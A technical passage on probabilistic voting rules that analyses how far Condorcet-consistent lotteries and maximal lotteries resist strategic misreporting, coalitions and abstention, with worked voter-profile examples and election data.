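- From a Condorcet winner x to the uniform lottery. The uniform lottery gives a chance to everything she ranks below x, so she can SD-prefer it to x only if she ranks x last. But then her honest ballot already opposes x in every comparison, and x wins them all. No other ballot can stop x.
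- From the uniform lottery to x. She can SD-prefer x only if it is her favourite, since she would otherwise lose her chance of getting her favourite. But then her honest ballot already supports x in every comparison, and no other ballot can make x the Condorcet winner.
- From x to another Condorcet winner y. If she prefers y to x, her honest ballot already supports y against x, and no other ballot can reverse that majority.

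The guarantee is a modest one, however. Suppose there are three voters and four alternatives.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True rankings** | a, b, c, d | c, a, b, d | d, c, a, b |
| **After voter 1 lies** | a, b, d, c | c, a, b, d | d, c, a, b |

In the true rankings, c is the Condorcet winner. After the lie, d beats c, c beats a and b, and a beats d, so the Condorcet rule gives each alternative probability 1/4. Instead of getting her third choice for certain, voter 1 now has a 1/2 chance of her first or second choice and a 1/4 chance of her last. Because of that risk, the two outcomes are incomparable under SD, so weak SD-strategyproofness permits the lie. But if a is worth 1 to her and d is worth 0, her expected utility rises whenever c is worth less than 1/2. With ten alternatives, a voter who ranks the Condorcet winner ninth could get an 80% chance of something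 better and a 10% chance of something worse by lying, and the definition would still not count this as manipulation.

The PC comparison does count it, because the lottery is more likely to return something better than c than something worse. PC-strategyproofness lies between the strong and weak SD conditions, so it is a natural candidate for a compromise.

### The impossibility for pairwise comparison

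With four or more alternatives and an odd number of at least five voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule violates PC-strategyproofness. Brandt and colleagues prove this in their paper on pairwise comparison preferences, settling a question that Brandt's 2017 survey left open.

The proof uses two profiles without a Condorcet winner, P and Q, which differ only in the order of voter 2's first two alternatives.

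| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | a, b, d, c | d, b, a, c | a, d, c, b | c, d, b, a | c, b, a, d |
| **Q** | a, b, d, c | b, d, a, c | a, d, c, b | c, d, b, a | c, b, a, d |

In both profiles, every alternative loses at least one majority comparison, so Condorcet-consistency alone does not restrict the lottery. But each profile differs by one ballot from three profiles that do have a Condorcet winner. The rule must elect the Condorcet winner in those profiles, and PC-strategyproofness therefore restricts the lotteries it can return in P and Q. Let p and q be the lotteries that the rule returns in P and Q, respectively.

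| Changed ballot | New Condorcet winner | Lie that must not pay | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, but voter 3 has a, b, c, d | b | Voter 3 moves to P | p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d) |
| P, but voter 4 has c, d, a, b | a | Voter 4 moves to P | p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b) |
| P, but voter 3 has d, a, c, b | d | Voter 3 moves away from P | p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(a) |
| Q, but voter 4 has c, d, a, b | a | Voter 4 moves to Q | q(c) + q(d) ≤ q(b) |
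| Q, but voter 2 has b, c, d, a | c | Voter 2 moves to Q | q(b) ≤ q(a) + q(d) |
| Q, but voter 5 has b, c, a, d | b | Voter 5 moves away from Q | q(a) + q(d) ≤ q(c) |

In the first row, voter 3's true ranking is a, b, c, d, and reporting it gives her b for certain. If she reports a, d, c, b instead, the profile becomes P. She likes a more than b, and c and d less, so she would PC-prefer this if p were more likely to return a than to return c or d. In the third row, P is the true profile, and voter 3's true ranking is a, d, c, b. She can get d for certain by moving it above a, and would do this if p were more likely to return c or b than to return a.

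The three requirements on p form a chain:

p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b).

The first term can be no larger than the last only if p(c) = 0. What remains is p(b) ≤ p(a) ≤ p(d) ≤ p(b), so a, b and d each have probability 1/3. The requirements on q give

q(c) + q(d) ≤ q(b) ≤ q(a) + q(d) ≤ q(c),

so q(d) = 0, and a, b and c each have probability 1/3.

Now let Q be the true profile. Voter 2 ranks b, d, a, c and faces an equal chance of a, b and c. If she reports d, b, a, c, the profile becomes P and she faces an equal chance of a, b and d. The lie only replaces c, her last choice, with d, her second choice, so she gains under any utilities consistent with her ranking. Any rule that gives voters no incentive to tell the first six lies must therefore give voter 2 an incentive to tell this one.

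For more than four alternatives, Brandt and colleagues put the extra ones at the top of voter 4's ballot and at the bottom of everyone else's. The same chains then show that the extra alternatives must have probability zero. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends the result to every larger odd number of voters.

It is an open question whether the theorem holds for even numbers of voters. Brandt and colleagues prove it for even electorates of ten or more if the rule is also *homogeneous*, meaning that the lottery stays the same when every voter is copied the same number of times. They duplicate all the voters and insert further profiles between P and Q. Homogeneity is a mild condition, so any counterexample with a large even electorate would have to be a rather peculiar rule.

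The theorem also excludes some rules that are not assumed to be Condorcet-consistent. If a rule depends only on the majority margins, is homogeneous and PC-strategyproof, and is certain to elect an alternative that every voter ranks first, then it must be Condorcet-consistent.

### Two weak properties that cannot be combined

The proof doesn't need full PC-strategyproofness. Weak PC1-strategyproofness is enough to rule out the first six lies, because one of the two outcomes is certain in each case. Weak SD-strategyproofness rules out the seventh, which is a gain under SD. Brandt and colleagues point out that this proves a stronger result, namely that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies both weak properties under the conditions of the theorem.

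Each property can be satisfied alone. The Condorcet rule is weakly SD-strategyproof, and maximal lotteries are weakly PC1-strategyproof, given a mild condition on how to choose when there are several. The Condorcet rule violates the proof's third requirement because it gives each alternative probability 1/4 in P, and voter 3 does better in the PC1 sense by making d the certain winner. Maximal lotteries meet all six requirements, since they return the one-third lotteries that the proof derives for P and Q, but they fail at the last step, where voter 2 gains.

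Assuming that voters maximise expected utility does not make Condorcet-consistency compatible with strategyproofness, even though such voters need not act on a PC1 gain. With four or more alternatives, the conflict that Lederer found for restricted sets of utility functions remains even if each ranking goes with a single function, the same for everyone up to the names of the alternatives. So even a designer who knew how much each voter valued her first choice, her second and so on could not build a Condorcet-consistent rule that made honest voting optimal.

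It is easier to protect an alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. One of Lederer's rules elects such an alternative with certainty and otherwise draws at random from all alternatives that at least one voter ranks first. Honesty is optimal for a voter if the gap between her first and second choices is at least as large as the sum of the gaps between her second choice and each lower one. Suppose that her favourite is worth 1, her second choice t, and everything else close to 0. With m alternatives, the condition is then roughly

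1 − t ≥ (m − 2)t, or t ≤ 1/(m − 1).

The second choice may be worth at most half as much as the favourite with three alternatives, and at most a ninth as much with ten. Lederer proves that little can improve on random dictatorship if the rule must be strategyproof for voters who are almost indifferent between their two best alternatives. An ex post efficient rule of this kind cannot guarantee an alternative a probability much higher than the share of voters who rank it first.

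### Three alternatives

With three alternatives and no majority ties, the Condorcet rule is PC-strategyproof. Richard Potthoff proposed it for this case in 1970 as a way to achieve strategyproofness. The uniform lottery over three alternatives is as likely to return something better than a voter's second choice as something worse. She therefore PC-prefers the uniform lottery only to her last choice, and PC-prefers only her favourite to the uniform lottery. These are the same two cases as in the proof of weak SD-strategyproofness, and she can't gain by lying in either because her honest ballot already ranks her favourite first and her last choice last.

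With four alternatives, a voter also PC-prefers the uniform lottery to her third choice. She still ranks one alternative below her third choice, so she can lie about how those two compare. Voter 1 did this in the three-voter example when she moved d above c.

When the number of voters is even, two alternatives can tie, so Potthoff's rule needs an extension. A *weak Condorcet winner* is an alternative that loses to no other alternative but ties with at least one. Brandt and colleagues define the extended rule as follows.

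| Situation | Lottery |
|---|---|
| x is the Condorcet winner | x with probability 1 |
| x and y are the only weak Condorcet winners | x and y with probability 1/2 each |
| x is the only weak Condorcet winner | x with probability 3/5, the others 1/5 each |
| Any other case | 1/3 each |

Two possible lies determine the number 3/5. Let x have probability α when it is the only weak Condorcet winner, and let y and z split the rest equally. In that case, x ties with y and beats z, and z beats y.

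If x beats z by only two votes, a voter whose true ranking is x, z, y can report z, x, y and create a tie between x and z, which makes the outcome an even lottery over the two. The voter prefers a draw from the honest lottery to a draw from this one with probability α/2, and has the opposite preference with probability 3(1 − α)/4. Honesty is therefore at least as good only if α ≥ 3/5.

Suppose instead that y ties with both x and z, while x still beats z, so the rule returns an even lottery over x and y. A voter whose true ranking is x, y, z can report x, z, y, which makes z beat y and leaves x as the only weak Condorcet winner. The honest report then gives a better outcome than the misreport with probability 3(1 − α)/4 and a worse one with probability α/2, so α can be at most 3/5.

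Brandt and colleagues prove that for three alternatives, this is the only rule that is PC-strategyproof and PC-efficient, treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and ignores pairs of voters with opposite rankings. PC-efficiency means that no other lottery is, in the PC sense, at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. With four alternatives, no rule has all these properties.

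### Profiles that always have a Condorcet winner

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to keep strong strategyproofness and restrict the profiles. If every allowed profile has a Condorcet winner and the rule elects it, no single voter can gain by lying, and no group can lie to the benefit of all its members. This holds whether the number of voters is odd or even. If a group's lies change the winner from x to y, at least one member who truly prefers x to y must have reported the opposite, and that member is worse off.

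Protection against groups rules out the mixtures of dictatorships and the Condorcet rule that are strategyproof for odd electorates. Brandt and colleagues show in their paper on Condorcet domains that the only remaining non-imposing rules are the Condorcet rule itself and dictatorships. Suppose one voter ranks c, a, b and all the others rank b, a, c. A proper mixture elects b or c at random, so every voter risks her last choice. If they all agree to put a first, each gets her second choice for certain. No voter then finds the honest lottery SD-at-least-as-good, but protection against groups requires at least one member of the group to do so.

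The restriction can hardly be relaxed. For odd electorates, Brandt and colleagues show that adding a single cyclic profile can be enough to leave only random dictatorships. On the original profiles, the rule puts weight w on the Condorcet rule and weight 1 − w on a random dictatorship. In the cyclic profile, every alternative x loses to some y by a majority. Suppose all voters who prefer y to x move y to the top of their ballots. These changes never swap x with anything, so a strategyproof rule cannot change x's probability. But y is now the Condorcet winner, so x receives only what the random dictatorship gives it. This holds for every alternative, so the probabilities in the cyclic profile add up to 1 − w. Since they must add up to 1, w is zero.

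This argument works only if a path of single swaps connects the new profile to the old ones without moving x. If a profile differs from all the others in at least two ballots, no single voter can reach it, so a rule can return anything there without becoming manipulable. This is why the Condorcet domain is only "essentially" maximal.

With an even number of voters, a Condorcet winner leads every comparison by at least two votes, so one voter can force a tie but cannot install a different winner. This allows some strange rules to be strategyproof on the restricted profiles. With three alternatives, for example, one such rule discards a ballot that ranks the Condorcet winner first and draws a dictator from the remaining voters. Under this rule, being the Condorcet winner lowers an alternative's chance of being chosen. Brandt and colleagues recover their results by using a fixed ranking to break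 majority ties.

The restriction must hold for the reported rankings as well as the true ones. In practice, voters can submit ballots that form a cycle, and the voting rule must still return an outcome. How reassuring the positive result is therefore depends on how often Condorcet winners exist and how narrowly they win.

### How often a Condorcet winner exists

The largest body of evidence comes from national elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses post-election surveys from 59 countries, covering 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections between 1996 and 2021. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The rankings derived from these ratings contain no majority cycle in any parliamentary election and one in a presidential election, in Peru in 2011. Reweighting that survey to correct for under-represented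 groups of voters removed the cycle.

They also drew 10,000 random resamples from each survey. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no resample contained a cycle. In their main analysis, only five of 8,099 groups of three alternatives were cyclic, so cycles below the Condorcet winner were almost as rare as cycles at the top.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute this to the left-right dimension. Voters tend to rate a party lower the further it is from their own position, so few of them rank the middle one of three parties last. This pattern can prevent cycles even when some voters don't follow it. In the 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents ranked the three leading contenders in a way that fitted the pattern. The Condorcet winner was the centrist party D66, which received only 12% of the vote.

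Barbaro and Kurella cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis (2025), which found that usually no party beat all the others, although every election had at least one weak Condorcet winner. Condorcet-consistency does not constrain the lottery when there are only weak winners. Barbaro and Kurella also mention two elections in which earlier work found a likely cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the US presidential election of 2016.

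Smaller studies with different data also suggest that cycles are uncommon. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* reconstructed possible rankings from ballots on which voters had only marked the candidates they approved of, and found a majority order without cycles in six of seven elections. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) used real ranked ballots and found that failures such as not electing a Condorcet winner when one exists are rare, though this result is about the American counting method and only indirectly about cycles.

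All of this evidence concerns elections, mostly with fewer than ten serious contenders and a strong ideological dimension. Applying the figures to choices with more alternatives or less structured preferences requires a separate check.

Although cycles are rare among sincere rankings, voters may still be able to create one by lying. In the Dutch survey, D66 led the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Random variation would hardly ever reverse both majorities, because the only ranking that helps to reverse both puts GroenLinks first and D66 last, and just 50 of 938 respondents held it. But D66's lead over GroenLinks was narrow too, and each VVD supporter who falsely ranked GroenLinks above D66 would reduce it by two. If enough of them did so, GroenLinks would beat D66, D66 would still beat the VVD, and the VVD would still beat GroenLinks.

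## How far maximal lotteries can be manipulated

Under maximal lotteries, a voter can sometimes gain from a lie whatever her utilities are. Brandt and colleagues give an example with the five-voter cycle from the first table of rules. Two voters rank a, b, c; two rank b, c, a; and one ranks c, a, b. One of the b, c, a voters reports c, a, b instead. The table shows how this lie and a smaller one, in which she only swaps b and c, change the majority margins and the lottery.

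| Her report | a over b | b over c | c over a | Probabilities of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a (true) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| c, a, b | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 |

Reporting c, a, b moves a probability of 2/5 from a, her last choice, to c, her second choice. The probability of b, her favourite, stays at 1/5. Brandt and colleagues present this as a PC-manipulation, but it also improves her outcome in the SD sense, so every voter with this ranking who maximises expected utility gains from it.

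The lie works because, in a cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. When the voter ranks c above her favourite, b, she narrows b's margin over c, which makes a less likely. When she also ranks a above b, she widens a's margin over b, which makes c more likely. The probability of b does not change.

The smaller lie, c, b, a, is also an SD improvement. It is the better of the two lies if she values c at less than the midpoint between a and b. She can tell that lying helps her without knowing her precise utilities, which matter only for choosing between the two lies.

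### Cycles of three alternatives

According to Brandt and colleagues, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker found that maximal lotteries are PC-manipulable in most profiles that have no weak Condorcet winner. For three alternatives and an odd number of voters, this report uses the formula for cycles to derive exactly how common opportunities for manipulation are.

Suppose again that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b each agree with two of these three results, and the other three rankings each agree with only one.

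- A voter whose ranking runs with the cycle can swap her two favourites. This lowers the margin between them by two, and that margin determines the probability of her last choice. If the margin was at least three, the cycle survives, her last choice becomes less likely and both others become more likely.
- A voter whose ranking runs against the cycle can swap her two least-liked alternatives. If she ranks c, b, a, for example, the swap adds two to a's margin over b. This makes c, her favourite, more likely and both others less likely.

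Both lies are SD improvements. There are always voters who can use the first, because a cycle needs voters with each of the three rankings that run with it. For instance, the voters who rank b, c, a outnumber those who rank a, c, b by half the sum of b's margin over c and c's margin over a. So in every cyclic profile, at least one voter can lie to get a lottery she prefers under any utilities that fit her ranking, unless every margin is exactly one and no ranking runs against the cycle. Only the original cycle with three voters meets both conditions.

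The gain can be tiny, though. With 1,001 voters and a cycle in which all three margins are 101, a voter who swaps her two favourites lowers the probability of her last choice from 1/3 to 99/301, less than half a percentage point. One vote matters much more when the margins are small, as they are with five voters.

The analysis applies more broadly than its restriction to three alternatives suggests, because maximal lotteries rarely give positive probability to many alternatives. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which fewer than four had positive probability on average. If a lottery gives positive probability to only three alternatives and has a comfortable expected margin over each of the others, a small change in the margins among the three leaves the others at zero, so the lies that work with three alternatives still work.

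### One voter against a Condorcet winner

When there is a Condorcet winner x, however, no single voter can, by misreporting her preferences, get a lottery that is more likely to select an alternative she prefers to x than one she likes less than x.

Suppose the number of voters is odd. Let p be the lottery that results when one voter lies, B the probability that p gives to alternatives she truly prefers to x, and W the probability that p gives to those she likes less. Since p is maximal for the reported ballots, its expected margin over x is at least zero.

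- If she prefers y to x, her honest ballot already supported y against x. Lying cannot improve y's position in this comparison, so y still loses to x by at least one vote.
- If she likes y less than x, she can switch her support from x to y, which changes the margin by two. As y lost by at least one vote before, it now wins by at most one.

The expected margin of p over x is therefore at most W − B. It is also at least zero, so B cannot exceed W and the voter does not PC-prefer p to x. She can only strengthen alternatives that she likes less than x.

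With an even number of voters, the guarantee is stronger because a Condorcet winner x leads every rival by at least two votes. The alternatives that the manipulating voter likes less than x can at best tie with x, so B must be zero. With an odd number, a single voter can dislodge x only if x leads some rival by exactly one vote.

The strategyproofness results for profiles with a Condorcet winner cover only lies after which a Condorcet winner still exists. The guarantee for maximal lotteries also covers lies that create a cycle.

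However, this guarantee is still in the PC sense. For voter 1's lie in the two-profile proof, B = W = 1/3, so she is indifferent under PC even when the lie raises her expected utility.

The guarantee also limits how often a single voter can manipulate, because a PC gain requires a profile without a Condorcet winner. In the spatial simulations with 15 voters, at most 2% of profiles with three alternatives and at most 41% of those with 50 can therefore be PC-manipulable. Brandl and colleagues also consider a model in which all rankings are equally likely, which they describe as highly unrealistic. In that model, a Condorcet winner exists with probability at least 63% when there are seven alternatives, so the probability that a profile is PC-manipulable is at most 37%.

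### Why maximal lotteries are weakly PC1-strategyproof

A PC1 gain must start from or end at a sure outcome. Brandt and colleagues state that no such gain is possible if the rule returns a sure outcome only when that outcome is the unique maximal lottery. A sure outcome x is the unique maximal lottery exactly when x is the Condorcet winner.

If honesty leads to x for sure, then x is the Condorcet winner of the true profile, and the guarantee above applies.

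If the lie leads to x for sure, then x is the Condorcet winner of the reported profile, and the argument works in reverse. Let p be the lottery when the voter is honest, and suppose the number of voters is odd. When she returns to her true ranking, x still leads every alternative she likes less by at least one vote. Against alternatives she prefers to x, its margin falls by at most two votes, so it trails by at most one. The expected margin of x over p is therefore at least the probability that p returns something worse than x minus the probability that it returns something better. Because p is maximal, this margin is at most zero. So p is at least as likely to return something better than x as something worse, and under PC1 the voter does not prefer x to p. For an even number of voters, the same steps show that p never returns anything worse than x.

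Without the condition on ties, a voter could gain by lying merely because of how the rule breaks ties. Suppose one voter ranks y, x, z and another ranks x, y, z. Every lottery over x and y is maximal, so a rule could return x for sure when both voters are truthful and y, the first voter's favorite, for sure when she reports y, z, x.

### How much a coalition can move

Voters can manipulate more when they coordinate. *Does the Condorcification of a Voting Rule Reduce its Manipulability?* (2016) points out that coalitions can manipulate profiles with a Condorcet winner even under Condorcet-consistent rules, contrary to a common belief. It also finds that, for a large class of rules, changing them to elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists never makes them more manipulable and makes most of them strictly less so.

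For maximal lotteries, the proof for one voter extends to a bound on coalitions, derived here. Let s voters agree on which alternatives are better than the Condorcet winner x. They may disagree about everything else. Let m be x's smallest margin over any rival. After the coalition lies, the alternatives its members prefer to x still lose to x by at least m, because honest ballots already gave them all the support the coalition has. The alternatives they like less can gain at most 2s. With B and W defined as before,

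(2s − m)·W − m·B ≥ 0.

If 2s is below m, both terms are negative unless B and W are zero, so x remains the certain winner. Otherwise, W is at most 1 − B, and substituting this gives

B ≤ 1 − m/(2s).

A coalition therefore cannot move more than 1 − m/(2s) of the probability to alternatives its members prefer. A PC gain requires B to exceed W. By the inequality, this is possible only if 2s − m exceeds m, so the coalition must have more members than x's smallest margin.

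An example with 100 voters shows how close a coalition can come to the bound.

| Ranking | x, z, w | x, w, z | z, x, w | z, w, x | w, x, z | w, z, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voters** | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

Here x beats each rival by 55 to 45, and z beats w by 51 to 49. The ten voters who rank z, x, w now report z, w, x. They cannot help z against x, but they make w beat x by 55 to 45. This creates a cycle in which x beats z by ten votes, z beats w by two, and w beats x by ten. The lottery, which had chosen x with certainty, now chooses z with probability 5/11, w with 5/11 and x with 1/11. The bound for this coalition is 1/2, only slightly above 5/11.

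For the liars, z is the best outcome and w the worst, and both are equally likely. They gain only if they value x at less than the midpoint between their values for z and w, so a voter who regards x as a good compromise has no reason to join them.

The result also depends heavily on how many of the ten take part. In the next table, z is worth 1 to them and w is worth 0.

| Number of liars | Probability of x | Probability of z | Probability of w | Lying pays if x is worth less than |
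|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 6 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 5/7 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 5/11 | 5/11 | 1/2 |

With five liars, x and w tie, and the rule may return a mixture of the two, which could only hurt the coalition. Six liars produce a cycle, but it mostly benefits w, their last choice. As more of them lie, w beats x by a larger margin and z receives more probability. A coalition that expects ten members but gets six therefore probably hurts itself.

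A narrower lead for x makes the lie more attractive. Suppose two of the x, z, w voters rank z, w, x instead, and one of the x, w, z voters ranks w, z, x. Then x beats each rival by 52 to 48. If the same ten voters lie, z receives 8/11, w 2/11 and x 1/11. The lie is a PC gain, and it raises the liars' expected utility whenever they value x at less than 4/5.

### Hoang's results and the size of the margins

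Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, proved that if there is a Condorcet winner, no group of voters who share the same ranking can gain in the PC sense by lying together. He credits the idea to Rémi Peyre, who had sketched a proof in an article for a general audience.

This does not contradict the 52-to-48 example, because Hoang's rule is Kreweras's version of maximal lotteries, which uses only the winner of each majority vote. After the group lies, the alternatives its members prefer to x still lose to x, and some of those they like less may now beat it. Because all wins count equally, the lottery can do at least as well as x only if the alternatives that now beat x are at least as likely as the ones the members prefer to x. The size of the group doesn't matter, because its members can reverse a majority but cannot make the reversal count for more.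 In the 52-to-48 example, Kreweras's version would give each alternative probability 1/3 after the lie, and the ten liars would be indifferent under PC.

A large group has more opportunities to manipulate the lottery when it depends on margins. One example is a profile of 15 voters that Hoang uses against a different rule. The alternatives are left, centre and right, and the voters' preferences follow this order.

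| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | left, centre, right |
| 3 | centre, left, right |
| 3 | centre, right, left |
| 2 | right, centre, left |

The centre beats the left by 8 to 7 and the right by 13 to 2. If the seven left-wing voters report the ranking left, right, centre, the right beats the centre by 9 to 6, creating a cycle. Hoang shows that the Schulze method, a deterministic rule, would then elect the left. It discards the weakest majorities, starting here with the centre's one-vote win over the left, until some alternative is unbeaten.

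The margin-based maximal lottery gives the left probability 1/3, the centre 5/9 and the right 1/9. The seven liars prefer the left to the centre and the centre to the right, so they are three times as likely to get a better outcome than the centre as a worse one, and they gain under PC. If they value the left at 1 and the right at 0, they gain in expected utility when they value the centre at less than 3/4. Under Kreweras's version this threshold is 1/2.

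Hoang proves that when voters' true preferences have a one-dimensional structure of this kind, his version protects against manipulation by any coalition, even one whose members disagree. The theorem holds even if liars submit ballots that do not fit the left-right order. This is an advantage over rules that elect the median voter's favourite, which require an official ordering of the alternatives and must reject ballots that violate it. But the 15-voter profile shows that the theorem does not hold for the margin-based version.

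Hoang also shows that, among rules that depend only on the majority margins, protection against groups with a shared ranking nearly determines the rule. If there are no ties and the margins of all pairs, measured as shares of the electorate, add up to less than 1, any such rule with this protection must return the same lottery as his. A designer who prefers the margin-based version for its consistency under merged electorates therefore gives up some protection against like-minded groups.

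Even Kreweras's version cannot protect against coalitions whose members have different preferences. Hoang proves with an example of seven voters and four alternatives that no Condorcet-consistent rule can. One voter reports x, y, z, w; one reports z, x, y, w; one reports x, w, y, z; two report y, w, z, x; and two report z, w, x, y. These ballots have no Condorcet winner, but several different lies could have produced them.

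| Possible true rankings | Honest winner | Requirement on the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| The two with z, w, x, y truly have z, w, y, x | y | p(z) + p(w) ≤ p(x) |
| The one with x, w, y, z truly has x, w, z, y | z | p(x) + p(w) ≤ p(y) |
| The two with y, w, z, x truly have y, x, w, z | x | p(y) ≤ p(z) + p(w) |

Together these requirements give

p(x) + p(w) ≤ p(y) ≤ p(z) + p(w) ≤ p(x),

so w has probability 0 and x, y and z have 1/3 each. Kreweras's version returns exactly this lottery. The margin-based version returns 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, which already violates the first requirement.

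Suppose that the voter who reports x, y, z, w truly ranks x, y, w, z, and the voter who reports z, x, y, w truly ranks z, x, w, y. If both vote honestly, w wins. If both lie, each has a 2/3 chance of an outcome they prefer to w and a 1/3 chance of one they like less. Both gain even though they disagree about y and z, because the first voter's lie helps z against w, the second's helps y against w, and each benefits from the other's lie.

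Brandl and colleagues note that no ex post efficient rule is group-strategyproof, not even random dictatorship, so vulnerability to coalitions is not specific to rules that follow Condorcet's principle. Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries both have a much weaker form of protection against manipulation by groups, which probabilistic versions of most common voting rules lack.

### Abstaining

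A voter can also try to manipulate an election by not voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that under every deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule, some voter can get a better outcome by abstaining, provided there are enough voters and alternatives. This result is known as the *no-show paradox*. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2019) gives a short proof that maximal lotteries avoid it.

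Let p be the lottery when everyone votes and q the lottery when a group of voters abstains. Since p is maximal for the full electorate, its expected margin over q among all voters is at least zero. Since q is maximal for the remaining voters, the expected margin of p over q among them is at most zero. Subtracting the second margin from the first gives the expected margin of p over q among the abstainers, which must therefore be at least zero. So at least one abstainer does not PC-prefer q to p. In particular, a voter who abstains alone never PC-prefers the resulting lottery.

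The same inequality almost characterises maximal lotteries. Brandl and colleagues show that every homogeneous, Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies it for all groups must return maximal lotteries. The Condorcet rule violates the inequality for some groups, but it satisfies a weaker version, in which no group can make all its members better off in the SD sense by abstaining.

Participation, like the guarantee for Condorcet winners, does not extend to every utility function. In the three-voter cycle, each alternative has probability 1/3. If the voter who ranks a, b, c abstains, every lottery over b and c is maximal. Suppose the rule then returns b with probability 9/10 and c with probability 1/10. If a is worth 1 to her, b 0.9 and c 0, abstaining gives her 0.81 on average and voting gives her about 0.63. Brandl and colleagues point out that Moulin's impossibility returns if voting must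 be at least as good as abstaining in the SD sense.

Maximal lotteries also don't guarantee that a voter gains by voting. Brandt and colleagues note that an additional voter may be unable to change the Condorcet winner, in which case her vote makes no difference. Random dictatorship does better, since each additional ballot raises the chance that the voter's favourite wins, unless that was already certain.

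### Raising an alternative can hurt it

Maximal lotteries satisfy participation but violate nonperverseness in Gibbard's sense, because an alternative's probability can fall when a voter moves it up her ranking.

The five-voter example already contains a violation. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c and one voter each ranks b, c, a; c, a, b; and c, b, a. All three margins are one, so each alternative has probability 1/3. If the voter with c, b, a reports c, a, b instead, the probabilities become 1/5 for a, 1/5 for b and 3/5 for c. Moving a up one place on her ballot therefore lowers its probability from 1/3 to 1/5. The probability a loses goes to c, her favourite, because c's probability rises with a's margin over b.

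Maximal lotteries still satisfy a weaker property called *one-way monotonicity*. If a voter with ranking R gains in the PC sense by reporting R′, then a voter whose true ranking is R′, facing the same ballots from everyone else, would not gain by reporting R. Brandl and colleagues prove this by adapting their proof about participation.

To see why, let p be the lottery when the voter reports R and q the lottery when she reports R′. The expected margin of p over q is at least zero with the ballot R and at most zero with R′. Since the other ballots are the same in both cases, R must favour p over q at least as much as R′ does. So if a voter with ranking R prefers q, a voter with ranking R′ prefers q at least as much, and she gets q by reporting honestly.

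In the five-voter example, a voter who truly ranks b, c, a benefits from reporting c, a, b, while a voter who truly ranks c, a, b would be worse off reporting b, c, a. This property is modest, but Sanver and Zwicker (2009) and Peters (2017) showed that no deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies even a weakened form of it.

### What a manipulator has to know

All the examples so far assume that liars know the other ballots. How much they need to know depends on whether they face a cycle or a Condorcet winner.

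To manipulate in a cycle of three alternatives, a voter only needs to know the direction of the cycle and have some assurance that any majority she weakens is larger than one vote. If her ranking runs with the cycle, she should swap her top two alternatives, and if it runs against the cycle, she should swap her bottom two. If she gets the direction wrong, either swap hurts her. For example, a voter who ranks b, c, a and wrongly believes that b beats c would swap them, which widens c's lead over b and makes her last choice, a, more likely.

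The published lottery shows how large the three majority margins are relative to each other, but not their direction, because its probabilities would be the same if all three majorities were reversed. A reliable poll on any one pair would reveal the direction.

This bears on the urn procedure, in which voters only compare two alternatives at a time. Brandl and Brandt suggest that a voter could draw her two balls in private and announce only the winner. Observers would then learn how often each alternative wins, but not see any votes on pairs. The long-run frequencies approximate a maximal lottery, so a manipulator who knew only these frequencies would be unsure which way to lie.

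Voters need much more precise information to manipulate the outcome when there is a Condorcet winner. In the 100-voter example, the ten voters who rank z, x, w must know that z beats w, which it does by only 51 to 49. If two of the voters who rank x, z, w ranked x, w, z instead, w would beat z by 51 to 49. The same lie would then make w the Condorcet winner, and the ten voters would get their last choice for certain. An ordinary opinion poll is not precise enough to tell these two cases apart.

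Suppose the liars consider both cases equally likely. If z is worth 1, x is worth t and w is worth 0, lying gives them (5 + t)/11 when z is ahead and nothing when w is ahead. Honesty gives them t either way. Lying pays only if

½ · (5 + t)/11 > t, or t < 5/21.

The uncertainty lowers the threshold from 1/2 to about 0.24, so only voters who regard x as nearly as bad as w should take the risk.

They must also guess what others will do. The ten voters who rank w, x, z might try the same trick and report w, z, x. Since z is ahead of w, this would make z the Condorcet winner, which is the worst outcome for them and the best for the z, x, w voters. Once the z, x, w voters have created the cycle, the 20 voters who rank x, w, z, the reverse of the cycle's order, can respond. If they all report x, z, w, they increase z's margin over w from 2 to 42. The lottery then gives x a probability of 21/31,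 up from 1/11, and z and w 5/31 each.

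## SD-efficiency: what it demands and which rules meet it

A rule can be inefficient even when every voter reports her true ranking. Efficiency has several versions because it depends on how voters compare lotteries.

### Ex post, SD- and PC-efficiency

An alternative x *Pareto-dominates* y if every voter prefers x to y. A lottery is *ex post efficient* if it gives no probability to Pareto-dominated alternatives, so the voters never unanimously prefer another alternative to the one drawn.

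The stronger criteria apply to the lottery itself, before a winner is drawn. A lottery q *SD-dominates* p if every voter finds q SD-at-least-as-good as p and at least one voter strictly SD-prefers q. A lottery is *SD-efficient* if no lottery SD-dominates it. *PC-efficiency* and *PC1-efficiency* use the PC and PC1 comparisons in the same way. A rule is efficient in one of these senses if every lottery it returns is.

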